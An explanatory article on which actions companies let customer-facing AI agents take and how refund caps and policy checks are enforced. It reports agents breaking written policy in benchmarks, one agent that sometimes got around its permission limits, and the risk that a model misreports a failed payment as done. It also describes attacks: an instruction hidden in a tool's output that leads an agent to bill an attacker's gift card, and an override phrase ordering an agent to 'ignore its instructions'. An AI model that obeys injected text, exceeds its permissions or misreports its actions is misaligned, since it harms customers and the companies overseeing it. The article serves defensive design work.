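# What companies let customer-facing AI agents do, and why price bargaining is often held back

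## What customer-facing agents do and which actions are held back

A customer-facing agent is software that talks with a company's customers, in writing or by voice, and can also act in the company's systems, for example by looking up an order, booking an appointment or sending money back. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce written replies. Companies put these agents on their websites and phone lines and in messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and some already rely on them heavily. PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant resolves nearly 45% of customer inquiries. The travel company HotelPlanner says its agents handle more than 250,000 customer interactions a day in a press release, *Reservations.ai Launches Early Access for Conversational AI Booking Engine for End-to-End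 Bookings* (2026).

Counts like these measure how many inquiries agents resolve, but not what the agents are allowed to do. Telling a guest when check-in starts and refunding the guest's stay both count as resolving an inquiry, but a company has far more reason to worry about the refund. Many companies now let agents take bookings, open insurance claims and issue some refunds, but many of them don't let agents haggle with customers over price.

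### How an agent works

Older chatbots followed a script. The customer typed a question or picked one from a menu, and the software matched it to a stored answer. IBM's *AI self-service* says these early bots were limited to predefined questions and often frustrated customers. Adding a language model makes the conversation smoother but does not by itself turn a chatbot into an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a system as an agent only if the model controls the workflow, meaning the sequence of steps that gets the customer what they came for. A system in which the model only words the answers and ordinary code decides every step is not an agent under this definition.

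OpenAI lists three parts of an agent: a model, instructions and tools. The company deploying the agent writes the instructions, which cover its policies, the tone to take and the cases to pass on. OpenAI recommends building them from existing operating procedures and support scripts, so an agent may well work from the same documents as a new call-centre employee. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund.

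When a customer's message arrives, the software passes it to the model along with the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools. The model then writes a message to the customer or calls a tool. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, allows only one of these per turn in its standard prompt. If the model calls a tool, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, which takes another turn. This repeats until the model replies to the customer or hands over to a person.

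A small part of a long conversation can decide whether an agent passes, as in an example from *τ-bench* (2024), an earlier test in the same series. A simulated customer of an invented shop wants to return an item. The agent may ask any questions and look up any number of records. To pass, it must make exactly one change to the shop's database (returning the right item from the right order, with the refund going to the right credit card), and its messages must include two correct figures, 54.04 and 41.64.

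The lookups in that example are read actions, which only retrieve information. The return is a write action, which changes a record, moves money or commits the company. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses the same split. It gives its agents "structured reads and consequential writes", with a policy manual that sets out the rules for who is eligible and who must approve. *CXBench* (2026) divides the tools more finely, into read, check, draft, notice and submit. A check tool evaluates a condition, a draft tool prepares a proposed action for the customer to review, and a notice tool supports a disclosure the company has to make. Only a submit tool commits the change. An agent with only the first four could do nearly all the work on a case and leave the last step to somebody else.

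An agent reaches the company's databases only through tools, so an agent without a refund tool cannot pay a refund, whatever the customer types. It can still promise one. *The AI Permission Map Every CX Leader Needs Before Scaling Support*, an editorial by Nixalkumar Patel, a product manager in online retail, separates what an agent may say, what it may recommend and what it may do. A company might let its agent explain how account recovery works but not start one, or let it recommend a return but leave the approval of a high-value refund to staff. Patel wrote the editorial after Reuters reported an account takeover incident involving Instagram's AI support bot.

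Escalation means handing the conversation or the decision to a person. The two triggers OpenAI names are repeated failure, such as not understanding what the customer wants after several attempts, and a high-risk next action. Companies can also set their own triggers. CX Today's *Meta Brings AI Business Agent to WhatsApp to Power 24/7 Customer Service* reports that businesses using Meta Business Agent on WhatsApp choose when a person takes over. Customers can often ask for a person themselves.

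### Four kinds of action

The things an agent might do for a customer differ in how much remains open when the customer asks.

An agent has the least to decide when it gives information. Shoppers at YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, two L'Oréal brands, track their orders and get answers from AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Quoting a price also counts as giving information if the price is already set. Meta's agent gives pricing details and answers questions about discounts, according to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users*.

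An agent can also carry out a transaction whose terms are already fixed. The company sets the price, the free slots and the conditions in advance, and the customer picks among them. For example, agents at Cars24, an Indian used-car marketplace, book test drives, according to OpenAI (2026). Opening an insurance claim is similar, because the form and the questions are set before the customer calls. Claims Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* reports that the US insurer's voice agent guides callers through submitting a claim.

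To decide whether a refund is due, someone has to establish the facts, such as when the parcel arrived, whether the buyer used the item, and whether the shop takes back that kind of item, and then apply the refund rule to them. Salesforce, which sells customer-facing agents, claims that they can process refunds with no person involved where the company's permissions allow it. OpenAI's guide recommends agents for refund approval because ordinary rule-based software handles exceptions and context poorly. It also lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight until the company has grown confident in the agent. These recommendations are compatible, because a language model can add the most in cases that call for judgement but also has the most room to go wrong in them.

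An agent has the most latitude when it can set the terms itself, such as the size of a discount. A discount or goodwill credit is a concession, meaning anything of value beyond what the customer is entitled to. At L'Oréal, a human adviser issues the discount codes. The adviser used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to do it, PYMNTS reports, but now types a prompt and the software handles those steps. Price bargaining also involves setting terms, and it is harder because the customer answers each offer with a counter-offer.

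Following a rule and using discretion can both result in money going to the customer, but a company has to evaluate them differently. If two employees get the same refund request under the same clear policy and reach different answers, at least one has made a mistake. If both are instead allowed to offer an annoyed customer up to $20, one can offer $5 and the other $15 without breaking any rule. The company can therefore check each refund decision against its policy, but discounts have no single correct amount, so it has to judge them by what they cost and what business they keep.

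In a single conversation, a customer might ask where a late parcel is, book a new delivery slot, ask whether the delay entitles them to a refund of the shipping fee, and then ask for additional compensation for the inconvenience. An agent may be free to handle the first two requests, allowed to handle the third only within limits, and barred from handling the fourth.

### The pattern across common actions

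The markings below are judgements based on a handful of company announcements, trade reports and vendors' product descriptions, not on a survey. These sources tend to advertise what agents can do and omit what they are not allowed to do.

| Action | Kind | Usual treatment | Named deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Fixed terms | Usually automated | Cars24's agents book test drives, according to OpenAI |
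| Claim intake | Fixed terms | Usually automated | Travelers' voice agent takes auto damage claims, according to Claims Journal |
| Claim approval | Rule applied to a case | Usually kept for people | Travelers, where claim professionals focus on resolutions |
| Claim denial | Rule applied to a case | Usually kept for people | None found in which an agent alone refuses a claim |
| Refund within policy | Rule applied to a case | Automated up to a limit | None found that names both the company and its limit |
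| Goodwill credit | Discretion | Usually kept for people | L'Oréal's advisers issue discount codes, according to PYMNTS |
| Account change | Fixed terms, after an identity check | Automated up to a limit | Instagram's support bot, which Patel cites as a warning |
| Price bargaining | Discretion | Usually kept for people, or not on offer at all | None found in which a company announces that it withholds bargaining |

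Booking is the most firmly established of these actions, though only for standard items. At the travel company Flight Centre, an AI agent gathers the parts of a complex holiday from many suppliers, but human advisers still put the holiday together, according to iTnews' *Flight Centre Global Leisure deploys AI agent to help build holidays*.

The claim rows are easy to misread because "automated claims" often means automated intake, where an agent records an accident but doesn't decide whether the insurer will pay. Approving and denying a claim are the same kind of action, since both apply the insurance policy to a loss. They can still deserve different treatment, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial leaves a customer without money the insurer owes. The four kinds of action therefore explain only part of the pattern, and the stakes of each action have to be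 weighed separately.

There is less evidence on refunds than the marketing suggests. destinationCRM's *Teneo.ai Launches Agentic AI for Airlines* describes a product that covers refund eligibility, vouchers, fees and exceptions, but it is a launch announcement and names no airline using the product. The marking in the table relies on OpenAI's advice to keep large refunds under human oversight. UD (2026), a vendor that advises small businesses in Hong Kong on Meta's agent, goes further and suggests sending refunds, complaints and pricing exceptions to people, with no exemption for small sums. A shop with a few dozen orders a week can follow that advice at little cost, but an airline could not.

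Salesforce lists password resets among the tasks its agents can do unaided. Patel would require independent authentication outside the conversation and have a person handle the risky cases. A reset is simple to carry out, but it is dangerous if someone other than the account holder requests it.

### Where agents do bargain, and where nobody does

Companies commonly hold bargaining back, but some let agents do it. Fortune (2024) reported on Nibble, a chatbot that haggles with shoppers in online shops. Social media users who failed to trick it compared who had got the best discount instead. Walmart uses a negotiation agent from the company Pactum, and Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) repeats Pactum's statement that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. This shows that a large retailer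 will delegate bargaining when it is the buyer, but not whether it would let an agent bargain with shoppers. Cars24 has also shown what it calls a negotiation agent, but ElevenLabs' *How Cars24 Automates 3+ Million Minutes of Sales Calls with Voice AI* describes it persuading a seller to choose Cars24 and doesn't mention any change in price.

A firm that doesn't let its AI agent bargain may not let its human staff bargain either. A supermarket cashier can't take 10% off the bill because a shopper asks, so a supermarket whose chat agent can't do this is treating the two alike. The useful comparison is with the person who would otherwise have handled the conversation. L'Oréal is a better example of a real difference, because its human advisers can offer discount codes, and PYMNTS does not list this ability among the AI tools for shoppers.

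### Why a capability may be missing

A company may have deliberately withheld a tool it could give the agent, either permanently or until the agent has a longer track record. LowCode Agency, a vendor writing for car dealers, recommends letting the AI schedule test drives but keeping it away from negotiation and objections about price, where the vendor says it does harm.

In other cases, the company has not built the capability yet. Travelers began with auto damage claims and plans to add other lines of business and more kinds of claim conversations. WhatsApp Business promises that Meta's agent will help with market research. That the agent can't do this today is not evidence that Meta thinks the task is too dangerous to delegate.

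A business may also hold back bargaining because it doesn't want to bargain. A shop that sells at fixed prices has no use for haggling by an employee or even a reliable AI agent.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has deliberately withheld a capability, hasn't finished building it, or never wanted it. A written rule or permission setting suggests deliberate withholding, and a published roadmap suggests unfinished work. Checking what human staff may do will often show that the business never wanted the capability. A list of features is much weaker evidence. 360dialog's list of functions for Meta's agent includes prices and questions about discounts but not bargaining, which fits all three explanations. Flight Centre's complex holidays are just as ambiguous. The company's product chief calls them "more complex than you realise", which suggests a technical obstacle, but also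 praises the knowledge that advisers add, which suggests that the adviser is part of what the customer pays for.

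## How a company judges whether an action can be delegated

A company deciding whether to delegate an action to an agent has to assess the action as well as the agent. It needs to know whether anyone can check the result against a record, whether the action can be undone, and how much one error costs. It also needs to know whether the customer gains from an error, whether the action legally binds the company, and how many cases a single flaw would affect. Published guidance covers some of these criteria well but barely mentions others.

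### The criteria

An agent's work is easiest to check when the company already has a record of the right answer. Software can check a booking against the free slots in the calendar before the customer leaves the chat. A refund for returned shoes is harder to check because the company has the delivery date on file but not the condition of the shoes. A goodwill credit has no correct amount to check against. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI systems, says that tasks that are hard to verify need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

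How soon a company can check an agent's work also matters. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents, describes one team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. Feedback on the agent's work arrives only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. By then, the agent may have repeated a mistake many times.

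A company can easily move a test drive that an agent booked for the wrong day, but a mistaken refund is harder to reverse because the recipient may not want to return the money. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the automation company Dayos considered reversibility before letting an agent handle requests to its IT helpdesk. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether it could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample of them. For another 30%, such as updates to the company's list of accounts, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

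For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by agents running on Claude, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is weak evidence about customer service, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering and at most a few per cent from customer service. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and customer-facing agents routinely send messages to customers.

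The cost of an error includes the money lost, the staff time spent fixing it and sometimes the customer's future business. It can vary widely within one kind of action, since a mistaken refund might be $15 or $1,500. Who bears the cost also matters. When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, most of the cost falls on the customer, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will rate such errors as low-cost, at least until customers complain or sue.

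An action is riskier to delegate when the person asking for it could gain from an error. Dayos puts password resets in its safest group, while Patel's table for customer support puts account resets in the most dangerous category, the only one he calls critical. The ratings are compatible because Dayos's agent serves the company's own employees, whereas anyone can open a chat with a shop and claim to own an account. Bookings and refunds differ in a similar way. A customer booked on the wrong day loses by the error and will point it out, but few customers will report a refund that was too large, and some will try to get one. Errors in the customer's favour are therefore more likely to happen and less likely to be noticed.

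Some actions also give the customer a legal right against the company. Confirming a sale does this, and a promise in the chat may do so too, even if the agent never calls a tool. Under the rule of apparent authority, a representative's actions can bind a company that let the representative appear authorised. Patel rates promises about delivery, availability or the outcome of a complaint as high risk, the same as starting a refund. IMDA says a company should consider requiring a person's approval for certain actions, including those that may trigger liability.

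An agent differs from an employee most in how many cases a single flaw can affect. An employee who misreads the returns policy might get a few dozen cases wrong before a colleague notices. If the same misreading gets into an agent's instructions, every customer with that kind of case gets the wrong answer. Changing the agent's model can have the same effect. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent that worked before.

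### What published guidance rates, and what it omits

OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether the company can reverse its effects, what account permissions it needs, and its financial impact. The software can use the rating to pause for a check or escalate to a person before a high-risk tool runs. One weakness is that a $10 refund and a $1,000 refund get the same rating if the same tool issues both. OpenAI's separate advice on large refunds partly makes up for this, but it doesn't say what counts as large.

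IMDA judges risk by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. An agent can do more harm if it has access to sensitive data or can change records, and it is more likely to fail if its task is complex or it is free to plan its own work. Separating likelihood from harm is useful because they call for different remedies. A company can make an error less likely by having the agent follow a fixed procedure, but this doesn't reduce the harm the error does if it happens.

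The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, treats delegation as a security problem. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes systems that can take damaging actions when a model's output is wrong or manipulated. It traces the problem to tools with more functions than the job needs, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without confirmation. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list reflects practitioners' judgement as well as incident counts, so the rise is weak evidence about how often such failures happen.

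| Criterion | OpenAI's tool ratings | IMDA's risk factors | OWASP on excessive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the answer? | Omitted | Omitted, though Dayos asked whether a person could review each step | Omitted |
| Can the company undo it? | Included | Included | Not named |
| What does one error cost? | Included as financial impact | Included as the tolerance for error in that line of work | Approval for "high-impact" actions, with no scale |
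| Does the customer gain from an error? | Omitted | Omitted; attackers come under a separate security exercise | Malicious users named as a cause |
| Does it bind the company? | Omitted | Contracts and sales mentioned under reversibility | Omitted |
| How many cases share a flaw? | Omitted | Partly, through the complexity of the system | Partly, through limits on the rate of actions |

IMDA, OWASP and OpenAI all recommend human oversight for the most damaging actions. IMDA and OWASP also recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, whereas OpenAI treats write access as one factor in a tool's rating. The largest gap in their guidance is what a customer could gain by manipulating the agent. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send $1,000, but treats this as a hostile message for a filter to catch. Such a filter won't stop someone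 who politely and falsely claims that a parcel never arrived.

This gap probably exists because the guidance is for agents in general, and most agents work for the person giving the instructions. Someone using a coding assistant wants the code to be right, but a customer asking for a refund may benefit if the agent makes a mistake.

### A decision rule, and where a cap comes from

Ratings can rank actions by risk, but they don't tell a company whether the saving justifies the risk. For that it has to compare what a case costs with an agent and with a person, including errors. Let L be the average loss per error, after the company has corrected what it can. Delegation is cheaper when

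agent's cost + (agent's error rate × L) < person's cost + (person's error rate × L).

The company should delegate an action when the saving per case is larger than the expected extra loss from errors, or **s > d × L**. Here s is the person's cost per case minus the agent's, d is the agent's error rate minus the person's, and L is the average loss per error.

The figures in the rest of this section are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent saves $4 on each booking but makes one more error per hundred bookings than staff do. Somebody notices nine out of ten errors in time, and fixing each of those costs $10. The tenth goes unnoticed and costs the company $210. L is then 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $210 = $30. The expected extra loss per booking is 1% of $30, or $0.30, so the company still saves $3.70. The agent's error rate could be 13 percentage points higher than the staff's and delegation would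 still save money.

The example also shows that meeting the first two criteria lowers L in the rule. When errors are easy to check, the company catches more of them, and when they are easy to undo, each one it catches costs less.

Refunds differ because L depends on the amount. If every error means paying a refund of x dollars to someone who wasn't entitled to it, and the company never recovers the money, then L = x. If the agent saves $5 per case and d is 2%, delegation saves money when $5 > 0.02x, or when x is below $250. That $250 is the company's cap, the largest amount the agent may grant without a person's approval. In general the cap is s ÷ d, so it rises to $500 if d falls to 1% and drops to $125 if d is 4%.

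Capping the size of refunds an agent can issue works better than allowing or forbidding all of them. Suppose 100 customers ask for refunds, 90 of them for $50 and 10 for $600. If the agent handles all of them, the company saves $500 and expects to lose an extra $210, for a gain of $290. If the agent handles only the $50 refunds, the company saves $450 and expects to lose an extra $90, for a gain of $360. Delegating every refund is still profitable on average, but including the ten large ones reduces the gain by $70.

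In practice, d is the difficult part to estimate because a company also has to know how often its staff make mistakes. Pan and colleagues surveyed teams with deployed systems and found that only 39% compared their agent with existing software or human work, while 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. A company that skips the comparison may use the agent's whole error rate as d. If the agent errs in 5% of cases and staff in 3%, d is 2 percentage points, and using 5% instead would give a cap of $100 rather than the correct $250.

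### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that d stays constant, but customers can learn which requests work and tell each other, as people did when they compared their Nibble discounts on social media. If customers spread a story that wins undeserved refunds and d rises from 2% to 10%, the right cap falls from $250 to $50. The company may not find out for weeks, because the customers who benefit have no reason to complain.

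People who have learned the trick will also ask for sums just under the cap. Some of them would never have contacted the company otherwise, so the agent saves no staff time by dealing with them. Under the rule, 1,000 honest requests for $200 each have an expected gain of $1 per request, or $1,000 in total. Five extra people who each talk the agent into a $200 refund would cancel that gain. A cap on each refund also doesn't stop one person from asking several times.

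Correlated errors, which come in batches because they share a cause, can produce a large loss all at once even when the average loss is acceptable. Suppose a shop refunds $100 to each of 1,000 customers a day. With d at 2%, the agent makes about 20 more errors a day than staff would, which costs the shop an extra $2,000 against a saving of $5,000. If the errors are independent, the loss will be roughly the same every day. If instead the agent is otherwise no worse than staff, but one day in fifty a faulty update makes it pay every customer wrongly, the average extra loss is still $2,000 a day and the rule still favours delegation. But on the day of the faulty update the shop loses $100,000, which a small shop might not survive.

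Errors of this kind are also hard to find in a trial. If bad days come at random, a 20-day trial has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. If a trial had none, the shop would conclude that d was zero and that it needed no cap. OWASP recommends limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given period, which gives staff time to notice the error before the damage grows, though it doesn't prevent the error.

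Rare, very large losses can also make the average misleading. Suppose an agent saves $4 on each account reset, d is 2%, and an ordinary error costs $20 to sort out. The expected extra loss is $0.40, a tenth of the saving. If one error in a thousand lets a thief into an account and costs the company $500,000, L rises by $500 and the expected extra loss becomes $10.40. That is more than the saving, so the company should keep resets with its staff. A trial of 5,000 resets would produce about 100 extra errors, with roughly a one in ten chance of including the expensive kind.

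A company might reasonably refuse to delegate an action that does well on average but could ruin the company. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), an earlier framework for deciding what to delegate to AI, makes the related point that because real tasks involve uncertainty, a rational decision needs more than a comparison of cost and benefit. A company can manage the uncertainty of refunds by limiting the size of each payment and the daily total. It's harder to limit the damage from a stolen account or an unfounded promise that thousands of customers have read.

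### What too much caution costs

Human staff are not necessarily safer, because they also misread policies and give things away to end unpleasant calls. If staff wrongly grant 6% of refunds and the agent wrongly grants 4%, d is negative. Delegation then saves money on average, even before counting wages, and the saving per refund grows with the size of the refund. A company would miss this saving if it compared the agent with an employee who never made mistakes.

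A company also loses money when it holds back an action that passes the test. Using the earlier refund figures, the company is $4 better off when an agent handles a $50 refund. A retailer that sends 100,000 such refunds a year to staff gives up $400,000, and its customers wait longer.

There is some evidence that companies are more cautious than they need to be. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people allow them in practice, and that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. But its strongest evidence comes from its own coding tool, and Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review. A coding tool also doesn't have to deal with customers trying to trick it into paying them. Pan and colleagues found that 83% of practitioners who had evaluated alternatives preferred their agents to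 other software or human work, but that figure covers only systems in use or in pilot, so it leaves out teams that tried an agent and gave up on it.

An approval step can also protect less than it seems to, because someone who approves 400 refunds in a day may be checking very few of them. IMDA warns that people who constantly review an agent's actions tire of alerts and start to trust the system too much.

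Review also reduces the saving. If an agent prepares a $600 refund and a person spends $3 worth of time checking it, the saving falls from $5 to $2. The arrangement is still worthwhile if the check brings the error rate down to what staff would have achieved alone. If the check catches only half of the agent's extra errors, d is still 1% and the expected extra loss is $6, so the company would do better to leave the whole case to a person.

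## How limits are enforced in software and by staff

A company can enforce a cap by writing it into the agent's instructions and relying on the model to follow them, or by building it into the software around the model, where nothing the customer types will change it. The choice matters at nearly every step of an ordinary refund.

### A $180 refund, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a customer tells an online shop that she returned a coat two weeks ago and wants her $180 back. The shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $125, a cap it calculated from the saving per case and the agent's extra error rate, so a person must approve this one.

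The first step is to identify the customer. The shop's website asks her to log in, and the login system attaches her customer number to the conversation. Every tool reads the number from there, so the model never supplies it. If the shop instead tells the model to verify who it is talking to, a stranger may pass the check by giving her name and postcode, or by claiming that a colleague has already checked.

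The agent then calls a tool that returns the orders under her number, including a $180 coat she bought with a credit card. A model that is only instructed to look up the order might skip the lookup and take the price from the customer's message. If the tool accepts any order number, the model might also open another customer's order.

Ordinary code now works out whether the refund is due. It checks that the coat came back within the return period, that the warehouse has scanned it in, and that nobody has refunded it already. A model that applies the returns policy itself can miscount the days or leave out a condition.

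*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which agents had a policy to follow, but no code enforced the order of its steps. When a business customer complained about an outage, the policy told the agent to offer a 30-day extension and then a 50% service credit before any refund. The credit step appeared in the record in only 14 to 20 of 30 trials, depending on the set-up. Premature refunds occurred in no more than four of 30.

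Code can only check facts the shop has on file. If a customer says they returned a coat but the warehouse has no scan of it, the code can't determine whether the parcel was lost or never sent, so a person should look at the case.

Next, the refund tool compares the amount with the cap. That amount should include any other recent refunds to the customer, because someone who knows about the cap may ask for $100 now and $80 later. A model instructed never to refund more than $125 could pay both without violating its instructions.

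Since $180 is over the cap, the tool puts a request in the approval queue instead of paying. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a similar step, in which the software detects calls to sensitive tools and pauses the agent until someone approves. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write the same idea as a one-line rule that blocks any protected call with no approval on record. The record has to come from the approval system, because a model left to determine whether an approval exists may accept a customer's false claim that a manager agreed to the refund yesterday.

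Once an employee approves the refund, the tool sends $180 to the card that paid for the coat. The approval covers only that order, amount and card, and can be used only once. If the model controls the payment, it might pay again after a time-out or send the money to the wrong place. In an example from *LEANGUARD* (2026), a retail agent reads an instruction that an attacker hid in a tool's output, then bills a price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. Code outside the model can block this because the card isn't on the customer's account and she hasn't confirmed the charge.

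Finally, the software logs every call, its result and the name of the employee who approved it. The shop shouldn't rely on the model's own summary, which could report a successful refund when the payment failed.

### How strong each restraint is

The table ranks the restraints from weakest to strongest by how hard they are for a persuasive customer or a mistaken model to get past. The ranking of human approval is the least certain, because its strength depends on how carefully the person checks.

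| Restraint | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Covers any situation the company can describe | The model may misapply it or give in to the customer |
| Second model that reviews actions or replies | Can take the whole conversation into account | Makes mistakes of its own and adds cost and delay |
| A person's approval | Can catch cases nobody planned for | Gets worse with volume, habit and missing context |
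| Limit in the tool's code | Gives the same answer every time | Checks only the facts it receives, and a bad rule blocks honest customers |
| Absent tool | Makes the action impossible | The agent can't help with legitimate requests and can still make promises |

There is good evidence that instructions alone are a weak way to enforce limits. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a fairly small model on *τ²-Bench* with the company's policy in its prompt. The model broke the policy in 66.3% of its write actions in the airline tests and 30.8% in the retail tests. The airline figure falls to 36.8% if a customer's single confirmation can cover several changes. When code checked each call before it ran, the violation rates fell to 2.6% in the airline tests and 6.9% in the retail tests.

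*LEANGUARD* also tested small models on *τ²-Bench*. They made at least 33 forbidden calls without a guard and none with one. The zero is less impressive because the guard and the count use the same policy. The share of tasks the agents completed did not change significantly, which is more informative.

Writing the code is difficult. *NOMOS* uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, and only 10 of its 79 candidate rules for the airline made it into the final set. One candidate required the customer to authenticate before any action. It blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no customer could have authenticated. Yu and colleagues look for such problems by replaying old conversations through the rules. In one development test, a rule refused 95.9% of the tool calls it checked in conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

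A second model can enforce a rule better than code when the rule depends on what the customer said. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared the two on 50 airline tasks. The figures below are the share of tasks each agent got right in all four attempts.

| Agent's model | Instructions only | With code checks | With a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
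| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code checks made two of the three agents worse overall. They stopped some forbidden changes but also blocked legitimate ones, because they used only the details of each call. They could not verify whether the customer had agreed to the booking or turned down insurance, and about two-thirds of the airline's requirements could not be checked from the call details alone. With the second model, which read the conversation, all three agents reliably refused the 24 requests that the policy forbade. However, 24 requests is a small sample, and Kang and colleagues were testing their own system.

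Code is still better suited than a second model to enforcing a refund cap. Comparing $180 with $125 doesn't require reading the conversation, and a customer can't talk code into a different answer. A sensible division is to let code check amounts, dates and account ownership, and to use a second model to check whether the customer agreed to something. The second model also slows the agent down. Yu and colleagues, who have a rival system, rebuilt the *PolicyGuard* system and found that it made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average, while their own code checks take microseconds.

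### What the agent can still promise

The checks on the coat refund apply only to tool calls, so they don't stop the agent from writing "I've refunded your $180" while the request is still in the queue. An agent with no refund tool could write the same sentence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rules about what an agent may say are outside the scope of their checks.

A company can have a second model check each reply before the customer sees it, though this adds some delay and the model will miss some problems. It can also search replies for amounts and words such as "refund", but a promise that the customer "won't be out of pocket" contains neither. Kang and colleagues likewise criticize systems that look for keywords in conversations, because they fail when someone rephrases. A safer option is to have the refund tool return a fixed sentence saying that a colleague will review the request,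 and to send that sentence unchanged. This works for the status of a refund but won't cover everything a customer might ask about it.

This gap matters more for bargaining than for refunds. Most of the cost of a refund is the payment, which code can control. In a negotiation, the agent makes a concession as soon as it writes "I can do $150", before any tool runs. The shop's checkout can reject that price, but the shop then has to tell the customer that it won't honour its own agent's offer.

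### What deployed systems do

Pan and colleagues conducted the broadest study of how companies restrain agents, collecting 20 case studies and survey answers about 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 case-study teams had set their agent's sequence of tasks in advance.

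In the interviews, systems that deal with people outside the company had especially restricted workflows. Their teams fixed the sequence of actions, chose which documents the agent could search, and required a person's approval at critical steps. Across all the case studies, six teams limited their agents to read-only actions. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but reported that the agent could sometimes get around those limits.

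Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from only 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, and 52% also chose evaluation by another model, so human checking is common but not necessarily the main method everywhere. The figure also covers human testing during development, so it isn't the share of agents' actions that staff approve.

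The evidence has other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues began with teams they knew at large technology companies and found others from there, mostly in the Americas. They distributed the survey through their own networks and events, and the sample leaves out firms that don't let staff discuss their systems. Six of the 20 case studies were still pilots. Only 40% of the surveyed systems mainly served external customers, so the step counts describe office tools at least as much as customer service. Models have improved since November 2025, and some teams may have loosened the limits on their agents.

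### Handing over work in stages

A company can require staff approval for only some of an AI agent's actions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gradually takes over support work as it learns from the staff who do it.

In the logging stage, the software records what support staff see and do, typically for a week or one business cycle. A small language model learns from these records to predict the next action. In the copilot stage, the model proposes actions and staff accept or correct them. The model can make clicks that don't affect the customer without approval, but staff must approve sending a message or closing the chat.

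Staff decisions in the copilot stage train a second model, called the critic. It gives each important action a score between 0 and 1, estimating how likely staff are to accept it. The action runs only if the score reaches a threshold; otherwise, the case goes to a person. The company uses past decisions to set the threshold so that staff would have accepted, say, 90% of the actions that run. At first, a person still confirms the end of every case. Once the results are good enough, the system can finish cases alone.

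The company tested this on live customers, randomly assigning about 15,500 to the new system and about 15,500 to human staff. Over seven days, staff actively spent 139 seconds per customer in the group using the new system, compared with 227 seconds in the other group, a reduction of 39%. The system completed 45% of sessions without staff, although this includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying. The saving was only 16% when compared with an older scripted chatbot, so the benefit depends heavily on what the system replaces.

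Another test measured how much staff time the final confirmation added. Removing it cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds per customer. The paper calls this a 25% reduction, but it is about 20%.

Trained evaluators scored random samples of 400 chats a day from 0 to 100 without knowing how the company had handled them. They checked whether the customer's problem was solved, whether the information was correct, and whether the procedure was followed, including identity checks. Scores did not differ significantly between the new system and human staff. This is fairly strong evidence about average quality, but the samples are too small to reveal much about rare disasters. A week's sample contains 2,800 chats, so an error that happens once in a thousand chats would appear about three times.

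A shop using this method would still need a refund cap in code, because the critic can give a high score to a refund that shouldn't be paid. The critic predicts what staff would accept, so if they routinely approve refunds they should have questioned, it will learn to do the same. Their rejections are unreliable too. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37% were acceptable. Staff had often rejected these only because they wanted to soften the wording.

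The paper is unclear about whether a person must approve messages to customers. Its ethics statement says this is required, but its description of the method lets the system send messages that the critic has approved. The second account fits better with 45% of sessions finishing without staff.

The most useful part for other companies may be how the system reverses automation. It tracks each type of issue separately, and if customer satisfaction or another measure drops for one type, it returns that type to the copilot stage without changing the others. Rare types stay in the copilot stage until there are enough examples to train a reliable critic. This limits how many customers a single flaw can affect.

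### Why approval by staff is weaker than it looks

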